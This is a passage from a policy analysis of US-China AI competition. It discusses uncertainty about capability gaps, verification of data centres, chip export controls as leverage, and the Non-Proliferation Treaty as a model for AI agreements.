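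Revealing that two states are close in capability makes a race more dangerous but gives both a stronger reason to avoid it. It also makes verification more important, because either of two equally capable states could gain another 0.06 by secretly lowering its safety to about 0.81 while the other complied with the agreement. With a capability gap of 1, the frontrunner would take every precaution anyway, so only the trailing state would be tempted to cheat.

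Openness about who is ahead also affects the two kinds of uncertainty in the earlier examples. A frontrunner that put its chance of winning at 80 percent and a trailing state that put its own at 40 percent were just too optimistic to reach a deal. A shared test that lowered either estimate by three points would make one possible. But in Forethought's insurance example, news that raised the American chance of winning from 50 to 95 percent would remove more than half of the surplus from a deal. Openness is therefore more likely to help governments that want an agreement because they fear a catastrophe than those that want one because they fear losing.

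These examples depend on governments revealing the truth. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and he later admitted that he had been bluffing. A trailing state has a similar reason to exaggerate, because it could get better terms, and a frontrunner may prefer to hide a lead that would frighten its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave these choices out of their model. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach by damaging trust.

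### What outsiders can see of the gap

Outsiders can compare publicly available American and Chinese models fairly well. They know much less about the best models each country has, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Suppose Chinese models reach the public seven months after American models of the same quality. If American companies hold their models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real lag is ten months. If those holding periods are reversed, the real lag is four months.

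Tests of released models are also open to dispute. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar questions or by letting it use more computing power to answer. Two tests can rank the same models in different orders, and a government that dislikes a result can easily argue that the test measured the wrong thing.

Even an accurate measurement of the lag would not show how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. That depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, which test scores don't measure. In Gan's scenario, that share of progress is initially 81 percent, but he calculates it from assumptions rather than measuring China's dependence on American research.

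Restraint is also harder to sustain when new AI models stay hidden. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies that can race or pace themselves, each company normally sees the other's capability immediately. In another version, a new AI model stays hidden for a fixed period before deployment, and it earns no profit and creates no risk until it is deployed. The companies start level, and each expects the other to pace itself. A company that secretly races can build a lead throughout that period, and it keeps the lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

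The longest lag at which the companies can sustain pacing depends on the hazard. In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.9, and with a discount rate of 3, it is about 0.61 in the model's units of time. With a hazard of 0.7, it is about 0.20. If the hazard is above 1, they can pace however long the lag is, and if the hazard is below 0.5, they can't pace even with a very short lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as the AI testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag. Doing the same between the United States and China would be harder, because each government would have to trust evaluators with access to both countries' unreleased models.

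Faster information doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can stop for good but learn only after a random delay that a rival has stopped. If they learn slowly enough, both may race until a disaster happens. If they learn quickly, they always stop eventually. But if each company also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, faster news shortens the wait for proof that the rival has stopped, which tempts each company to let the other stop first. When trust is at an intermediate level, faster detection can prevent an outcome in which both would have stopped at once, and only even faster detection restores it.

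### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

An agreement needs a way to catch cheating, and inspections can usually do this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors would also learn other secrets, which the inspecting state could exploit in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to detect it. A secret attempt costs *k* and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period, in which case the state gains *G*. If it does not succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. *S* is the surplus from the agreement, all of which the other state could offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw after a violation. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the first state can be relied on to comply if

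[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

In an illustrative example, the agreement is worth 100 in total. Without it, a conflict would leave the inspecting state with 50 and the inspected state with 40, so *S* is 10. Successful secret arming would raise what the inspected state gets from a conflict from 40 to 80, and each attempt costs 0.2. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, inspectors must be able to detect at least 31 percent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, rising to at least 72 percent if the chance is 20 percent.

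The inspecting state must also prefer the agreement to exploiting what it learns. The inspected state could always shut the inspectors out and arm openly, which would be worth about 44 to it with a 10 percent chance of success. That leaves at most 56 for the inspecting state, so what it learns must not improve its prospects in a conflict by more than about 6. With a 20 percent chance of success, the limit would be about 2. So when cheating is quick, an agreement needs more intrusive inspections but can tolerate less exposure.

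In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. A deal can also work without inspections if intelligence agencies can detect violations. The great powers limited battleships between the world wars because spies would almost certainly notice one under construction.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how the trade-off can prevent a deal. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding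 weapons, and the dispute contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Iraq's weakness made inspections more dangerous for it, because the United States had the means to act on whatever the inspectors found. A state that trails in AI and fears sabotage might similarly worry about showing a stronger rival where its data centres are and how they work. It might also want to hide how far behind it is. In the early 1930s, the British government opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. Checking compliance can also unintentionally reveal who is ahead.

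Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

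### Inspecting data centres

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to AI. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

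A missile in a fixed silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who visit the factory may see many trade secrets. Nuclear technology falls between these extremes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. States have therefore accepted nuclear inspections that they would probably refuse in their biotechnology industries.

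Daley places large data centres between missiles and biotechnology in how easily outsiders can monitor them. They are hard to hide because they are big, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from a few suppliers. But the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day, and the two uses look alike from outside.

As an example, Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither has to limit its AI. The agreement is only meant to give *reciprocal warning*, so that neither is taken by surprise. Even so, inspectors might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how it connects them and what it is running. From this they could work out how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis and how its leading laboratories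 organise their research.

AI can help inspectors find a hidden training run, but it can also help them infer a laboratory's schedule from records that look harmless. A government that expects this will release less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand closer inspections, which make the first government even more reluctant to share data.

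Nuclear negotiators faced a similar dispute in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban on nuclear tests required inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

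Daley's main proposal is *filterability*, which means designing monitoring to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what data the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that this would work against a hostile state. The size of a training run is also becoming a less reliable guide to what AI can do, since better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power and a model can gain abilities by using more computing power after training. A warning is also of little use if it arrives after a rival has trained and copied its model.

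The harm from exposing secrets could rule out an agreement that would otherwise work. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes only the resources it uses. In his main example, halving that cost would let the two countries sustain a pause for about 32 months instead of 19, but doubling it would rule out a pause altogether. If a government feared the loss of its secrets as much as it minded the direct cost of monitoring, the effect would be the same as doubling that cost.

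### A frontrunner with a durable lead

Daley argues that reciprocal warning appeals to both states if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. Each gives up some secrecy but no longer has to prepare for every possible surprise. A frontrunner that expects its lead to be durable and decisive has no such reason to join, because warning would give its rivals time to respond, which it wants to prevent. The trailing state would welcome the arrangement because it would gain that time.

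Whether the frontrunner would accept openness depends more on how long it expects its lead to last, and what it would gain from that lead, than on how large the lead is today. A state that is a year ahead but expects its rival to catch up would still benefit from the warning that openness provides. A state that is three months ahead might refuse openness if it thought three months were enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

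The argument is also weaker for agreements that do more than give warning. A frontrunner that fears a catastrophe might accept monitoring in exchange for a joint pause, and one that fears sabotage might want its rivals to see that it isn't trying to break away. But neither reason requires it to value its own openness as much as its rivals'. In the example with a gap of 1, only the trailing state was tempted to cut corners, so a frontrunner could have good reason to demand inspections of its rival while refusing the same inspections at home.

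## Whether a dominant state can impose an agreement

A frontrunner that demands inspections of its rival but refuses them at home would probably need more than persuasion. It might try to secure an *imposed agreement*, which the weaker state accepts because the stronger one has made refusing worse than accepting. In bargaining terms, the frontrunner worsens its rival's outside option (what the rival can expect without a deal) until the rival prefers poor terms to no agreement.

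### Dominance and cooperation in theory

The idea that cooperation depends on a dominant power comes from economic history. In 1973 the economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of one. He argued that Britain could no longer keep trade and lending going in a crisis, and the United States was not yet willing to. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Gilpin gave a less flattering account of dominant states, arguing that they write rules that suit themselves and enforce them until a rising power is strong enough to challenge them. Scholars call the general claim *hegemonic stability theory*, after the word "hegemon", which means a state powerful enough to set the rules for others.

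Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted that the United States led the creation of the main international economic institutions after the Second World War. But he argued that such institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the dominance that produced them. He also argued that states with strong enough shared interests can sometimes create them without a dominant power.

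If Keohane is right, rules that the United States established while it led in AI might outlast its lead. However, the states that accepted American leadership after 1945 were mostly allies. Keohane thought that by the early 1980s the Europeans were deferring less, partly because they were less convinced that their protection from the Soviet Union depended on it. China gets no such protection from Washington, so it has less reason to defer.

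In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner pointed out that states may all want a deal but disagree about which one. Suppose two states could adopt either of two standards for testing AI. One standard is worth 6 to the frontrunner and 3 to the trailing state, the other is worth the reverse, and having no common standard is worth 1 to each. Both states gain from either standard, and Krasner argued that power determines which one they adopt. A powerful state can choose who takes part in the talks, act first, or use threats and rewards to change what each option is worth. In this example, the frontrunner could start using its preferred standard, and the trailing state would follow because 3 is better than 1.

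Krasner's evidence from international communications gives only limited support to the idea that dominance produces agreements. States agreed on how to allocate the radio spectrum, which none of them could settle alone. They reached no agreement on broadcasting across borders or on satellite imaging of other countries, where power was lopsided and they disagreed about basic principles. A state that can already do what it wants has little need for a treaty. Limits on AI would resemble radio spectrum allocation if a trailing state's AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone, because the leading state would then need the trailing state's cooperation. If the leading state worries only about losing the race, satellite imaging is the closer parallel.

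Powerful states can even get others to join arrangements that leave the joiners worse off than before. Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, calls this *go-it-alone power*. A few states set up an arrangement that would benefit them even if nobody else joined. Others can't return to the old situation, and they join because staying out is now worse than joining. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once the United States and Canada had agreed on free trade in 1988, Mexico risked losing investment to Canada if it stayed out, whether or not it had wanted a trade bloc.

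Suppose a state valued the old situation at 5, and now values exclusion at 2 and membership at 3. It joins voluntarily but ends up 2 worse off than before. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions, but disagreed with his explanation of why weaker states now band together less against stronger ones.

The United States and its allies could use go-it-alone power to spread safety rules by selling advanced models and chips only to countries that followed them. This power would be much less effective at spreading restraint. If the coalition slowed its own AI development, a state outside it could catch up more easily, so staying out would become more attractive. The coalition would also have to put some other pressure on outsiders.

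### What coercion requires

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, applies the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic coercion. The coercing state must need the trade less than its target does. The target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. The demand must be modest, because no amount of economic pressure will make a state give up something it considers vital to its survival.

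By these standards, a decade of American tariffs and export controls was poorly designed. Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more in China than at home. China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. The underlying demand was that China accept American dominance in advanced technology indefinitely, which Beijing was never likely to do.

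Coercion also requires the target to believe that the pressure will end if it complies, and the coercing state to notice if it cheats. A simple model combines these requirements. Let *L* be the target's loss from the pressure and *C* its cost of complying. Let *a* be the chance that the pressure really ends once the target appears to comply, and *d* the chance that the leader detects cheating and restores it. The target does best by complying honestly only if

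d × a × L > C

In these illustrative cases, complying costs the target 0.1.

| Situation | *L* | *a* | *d* | *d* × *a* × *L* | Does the target comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure, believable relief | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.144 | Yes |
| Substitutes halve the target's loss | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.072 | No |
| Cheating is easier to hide | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.080 | No |
| The leader can do twice the damage, but relief is unlikely | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.072 | No |

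More power to punish can therefore make compliance less likely, if it also makes the leader's promise of relief less believable.

To impose an agreement, the leader must also want limits on AI. A state with leverage over its rival can use that leverage for other things. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

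### Why a stronger leader is harder to trust

A target that gives in has to rely on the leader to stop pressuring it. As the leader grows stronger, it needs the target's cooperation less, and the target can do less if the leader breaks its word. The leader can also return with a larger demand, perhaps after the first concession has weakened the target.

Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the United Nations should lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Iraq could therefore expect sanctions to continue even if it complied, which gave it less reason to do so.

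Some kinds of pressure get the frontrunner better terms without making a deal any easier to reach. In the earlier catastrophe example, suppose an embargo on chips raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 70 to 90 percent. The range of acceptable deals moves by 0.17 in the frontrunner's favour but is still 0.15 wide. The embargo also benefits the frontrunner whatever its rival does, so the rival can believe a threat to impose it but not a promise to lift it.

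A tariff has the opposite problem. Suppose that the frontrunner's chance is still 70 percent and that, without a deal, a tariff would lower the trailing state's payoff by 0.1 and the frontrunner's by 0.03. The range then widens to 0.28, and the most the frontrunner could obtain rises from 0.745 to 0.845. The frontrunner would willingly drop the tariff after a deal, because the tariff hurts it too. But for the same reason, the trailing state may doubt that the frontrunner would keep the tariff for long, and may decide to wait.

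### Leading first and negotiating later

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States wait to negotiate with China until the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence decisively. He argued that China would then negotiate because it would know it could not win. It would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

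Later that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply of chips and restrict its adversaries' access to them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

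Anthropic made a similar case in its 2026 essay on AI leadership in 2028. The company expects a large lead to reinforce itself by attracting allies, customers and scientists, and to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also favours pressure alongside talks. It argues that the risk of falling further behind shapes China's AI priorities more than the risk that terrorists or criminals will misuse AI. Fear of falling behind might lead China to negotiate, but it might also make China unwilling to accept any limit that slows its attempt to catch up.

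Under these proposals, the United States would use its power when that power is greatest, which is also when its promises are hardest to enforce. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference would come from a state that could soon interfere wherever it liked. In his version, the United States does have a reason to offer good terms, because it would want to avoid last-minute sabotage. But China can read these proposals too, and if it expects an ultimatum in a few years, it has good reason to make itself harder to coerce before then.

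There is little evidence so far. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) argues that the first American-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved nothing because the United States lacked the leverage it has now. But American controls on advanced chips had already been in force for a year and a half. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a modest agreement was possible without the larger lead that Anthropic wants.

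A more recent proposal, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), starts from the view that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it in second place permanently. It calls for the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The aim is to slow both countries, whereas Anthropic wants to slow China so that the United States can stay ahead.

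A mutual deal should make American promises easier to believe, since China would see the United States accepting limits too. A threat that Washington has not yet carried out may also be easier to trade away than a control already in force, because officials and companies have not come to depend on it. But if the United States used its leverage to secure a lasting lead of 12 to 24 months, China could reasonably see the deal as the permanent second place that Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse.

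### Chip controls as leverage

The usual proposal for carrying out a threat to slow China's AI is to restrict its access to chips. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor the United States could control. Chhabra, who heads national security at Anthropic, estimated that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and that American-designed chips are produced in about 100 times the quantity. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chip manufacturing, and export restrictions prevent China from buying them. Chip restrictions therefore come closer than tariffs did to withholding something the target can't get elsewhere.

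American policy on selling advanced chips to China has wavered. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, but not of the newer Blackwell generation. The resulting licences covered 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

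Far fewer seem to have arrived at first. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them.

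A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to chips outside China. Until then, Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centres, because the controls covered sales but not remote use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a set limit, roughly that of 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings. Centres that already exceed the limit for such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Because buyers might divert advanced chips to China, the rule also requires licences to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

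For now, these controls serve more to deny China chips than to bargain with it. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said it was meant to protect national security (BIS, 2026). In its announcement, the bureau asked nothing of China and mentioned no conditions for lifting the restrictions. In the coercion model, the chance of relief is then close to zero, so the controls give China no reason to accept limits on its AI, though they may still slow China down.

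To use its chip export controls as leverage, the United States would have to offer to relax them. Supporters of a large American lead would find this hard to accept, because they think the controls keep China behind. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others argue instead for continuing to sell chips to China, to keep it dependent on American technology. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off the supply, and each chip sold in the meantime strengthens China's AI programme.

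### Smuggling and substitution

China can also escape the pressure. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones (*distillation*), which gets them similar abilities with less computing power. A ban on chips doesn't directly prevent this, though Anthropic argues that distillation still requires a minimum amount of computing power.

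Replacing foreign chips with domestic ones is slower but may matter more. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that trend continued, China would become more dependent on foreign chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers what would happen if Chinese production grew faster. It compares a transactional policy, under which Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, with strict enforcement and no H200 sales. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

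| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, the ratio is the same under strict enforcement with fast Chinese production as under a transactional policy with slow Chinese production. US leverage by then will depend heavily on Chinese factories, which the United States can slow but not control. If it wants to trade chips for limits on AI, it may get more in 2027 than in 2030.

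China can also choose to reduce its dependence. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips so that its own industry can grow. Chhabra thinks the Chinese government would buy advanced American technology only until it could replace it. The threat of a cut-off weakens each time the government accepts a short-term loss to become less dependent. Using the threat may speed this up, because it confirms that relying on American chips is dangerous.

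### Retaliation and nuclear weapons

Pressure on China also harms the United States. China controls about 70 percent of the global supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted their export. That October the two presidents endorsed a truce in Busan, South Korea. China paused its most sweeping controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and the United States withdrew a rule that would have extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of companies it had already sanctioned. Kritik Bakis' *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China* describes the result as effectively a Chinese veto over some American security measures. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that over the following months the administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage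 because it feared upsetting the truce.

Any such veto is incomplete, since Washington imposed the November 2026 rule, a major new control, days before another presidential summit. Even so, Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls. A lead in AI does not help a state open mines or refineries in the short run. A state can therefore be dominant in AI and still be too vulnerable to retaliation to apply the pressure needed to impose an agreement.

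Because China has nuclear weapons, the United States can threaten its prosperity but cannot credibly threaten to conquer it if it refuses to sign. If Chinese leaders believed that giving up advanced AI would endanger the country's survival, they could refuse and accept the economic losses. Superintelligence might change this by enabling the United States to destroy China's nuclear weapons before China could use them, but China might sabotage American AI before the United States gained that ability.

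### What dominance can obtain

A state that signs an agreement under pressure may not comply with it. Cato Institute's *The ‘No Headline’ China-US Summit Was Very Revealing* gives the 2020 "Phase One" trade deal as an example of an unbalanced agreement, in which China made a long list of promises after two years of American tariffs. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that China bought none of the additional $200 billion of American exports it had promised, though the pandemic disrupted trade in the same period. Trade statistics made the shortfall easy to see, but compliance with an AI limit would be much harder to monitor, and a government that had accepted the limit only under pressure would look for ways around it.

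An imposed deal also depends on the balance of power that produced it. If China built its own chip industry by 2032, terms that reflected American dominance in 2027 could create the mismatch that Powell warned about. Keohane's argument that institutions can outlast dominance applies best to those that members have come to value for their own sake. A channel for reporting AI accidents could become valuable in this way, but a ceiling that China accepted only to get chips probably would not.

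A dominant state is therefore most likely to secure agreements that require little sacrifice from the trailing state. The trailing state may adopt the frontrunner's testing standards to gain access to a market, or join a protocol to keep models away from criminals because it also fears criminal misuse. China Focus suggests a channel for warning about incidents involving AI in military command systems. The channel would need only one empowered official on each side. Both countries would gain from it even if they were equals, so dominance would mostly affect its details.

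A frontrunner with enough leverage might also get a trailing state to accept limits that the frontrunner does not accept itself, as the five recognised nuclear powers did with other states in the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Verification would be the weak point, because the trailing state would have to open its data centres to a rival that had just been trying to harm it.

Pressure on a rival does not limit the leading state's own AI development. The leading state will accept limits only if it fears its own AI or must accept them to win the rival's consent. Rhodium Group describes a view that would give the United States both motives. On this view, if fully automated AI research is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too, so Washington should use its leverage to get both countries to limit their pace.

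Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about restraint without a deal. He argues that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. The United States might therefore lose little or no speed overall by pacing its AI development. He also considers what would happen if export controls failed during the slowdown, which would undermine the advantage that pacing depends on.

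If Parrack is right, a dominant United States could pace its own development without an agreement, and would have less need to coerce China into one. But the next administration can drop a policy that the United States adopts alone. China never agreed to the export controls slowing it, so it would have no obligation to hold back if it found a way around them.

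## Nonproliferation bargains and mutual restraint compared

An agreement that binds a country's rivals could take one of two forms. In a *nonproliferation bargain*, trailing states give up a dangerous capability that the leader keeps, and receive something in return. In a *mutual restraint agreement*, all parties accept the same kind of limits on their own AI.

The main precedent for a nonproliferation bargain is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The most detailed proposal for mutual restraint in AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025.

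| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Proposed superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the leading states give up | Some civilian technology, and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Large training runs, and research that would make AI more capable |
| What the other states give up | Nuclear weapons | The same as the leading states |
| What the other states receive | Civilian technology, and fewer nuclear-armed neighbours | Supervised use of AI chips, and protection from anyone else's superintelligence |
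| Who verifies | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A new technical body, alongside separate American and Chinese checks |
| Response to a breach | Usually sanctions | Sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article II of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV gives every party a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all of them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their weapons in the meantime. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) describes help with civilian nuclear technology and the promise of disarmament as what other states received for giving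 up the bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not originally plan to offer civilian nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), by the end of 1966 they had agreed only that nobody should transfer nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The superpowers had reason to listen, because several of the objectors were on a 1958 American intelligence list of countries that could build a bomb within a decade. In the second half of 1967, the superpowers began revising the draft treaty to guarantee access to civilian technology, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

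The historian Dane Swango doubts that the nonproliferation treaty was a trade. When the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed itself to helping the states that signed, and it was willing to help some that didn't. But Swango also reports that non-aligned countries and the superpowers' allies said they could not join unless they got something in return.

About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is hard to establish how much of this restraint is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, but also that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers gave nuclear help only to countries that had joined nonproliferation agreements, which persuaded some to join.

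### Who enforced the treaty

Some scholars see the NPT as a grand bargain that most states wanted, and others as a cartel run by the superpowers. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that it had to be both. Most states complied voluntarily because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce them. This was feasible only because so few states had to be coerced. Coe and Vaynman checked the theory against data on how the superpowers treated states that stayed out or cheated, and concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation.

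They trace the collusion to the trouble that France had caused within NATO, and China for Moscow, once they had nuclear weapons. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees. He thinks the main reason was that the Soviet Union had gradually caught up with the United States in strategic weapons. Once Moscow could strike American cities, Washington had to stabilise the arms race, and sharing nuclear weapons with its allies became too risky.

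If Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States and China might work together to keep dangerous AI from other states even if one were far ahead, provided that both feared what those states would do with it. If Nuti is right, they are more likely to cooperate when each can seriously harm the other. China's nuclear weapons might be enough of a threat, but an American lead that made them less threatening would remove part of the motive to cooperate.

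Some scholarship also supports the view that dominance helps. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the factors behind American success in nuclear nonproliferation are declining, so the United States will be less able to make and uphold deals and will have to "pay more" for them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, instead attributes the system's erosion to growing competition between the great powers. A frontrunner in AI could be strong enough to obtain promises from small countries while giving little in return, and still need its main rival's help to enforce them.

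### Paying a state not to build

The political scientist William Spaniel has studied why a state would accept concessions instead of building a weapon, and why its rival would keep providing them. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models a state that can pay for a weapon to become more powerful. If the state fears a preventive attack, or if the weapon costs too much, it doesn't build one and its rival concedes nothing. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions in line with what the weapon would be worth, and the state accepts.

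Suppose a state gets 20 percent of a disputed benefit each year without the weapon and would get 50 percent with it. Building the weapon takes a year and costs as much as the whole benefit is worth in that year. The state values each year 90 percent as much as the one before. If one year's whole benefit counts as 1, doing nothing is worth 2 to the state and building is worth 3.7. A concession that gives the state 37 percent of the benefit every year is also worth 3.7, so the state will accept it.

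The rival keeps 63 percent, worth 6.3 to it, compared with 5.3 if the state builds. The difference of 1 is the building cost that the deal saves. If the rival ever stops making concessions, the state will build and the rival will lose this saving, so the deal does not depend on trusting the rival's goodwill. If the weapon cost 2.7 or more, the state would not build it and would get no concessions.

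The arrangement depends on the state remaining able to build. CISAC's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a summary of a talk by Spaniel, gives the expected loss of that ability as one of two main reasons states acquire weapons even when a deal is available. Suppose the state in the example could build this year but never again. It would expect only 20 percent of the benefit from next year on, so holding back would be worth only 2.8 even if it received the entire benefit this year, and it would therefore build.

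A state trailing in AI could face the same choice if it expected tighter chip controls to put the most advanced AI permanently out of its reach.

Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The late deals are more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. If this applies to AI, a trailing state that is catching up has reason to hold out for better terms, while one that is clearly falling behind does not.

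### Sharing technology instead of money

Stafford and Trager applied the NPT's exchange to a race for transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. In their model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can give up 1 unit of payoff to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any new discovery by the more advanced state might be the breakthrough. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

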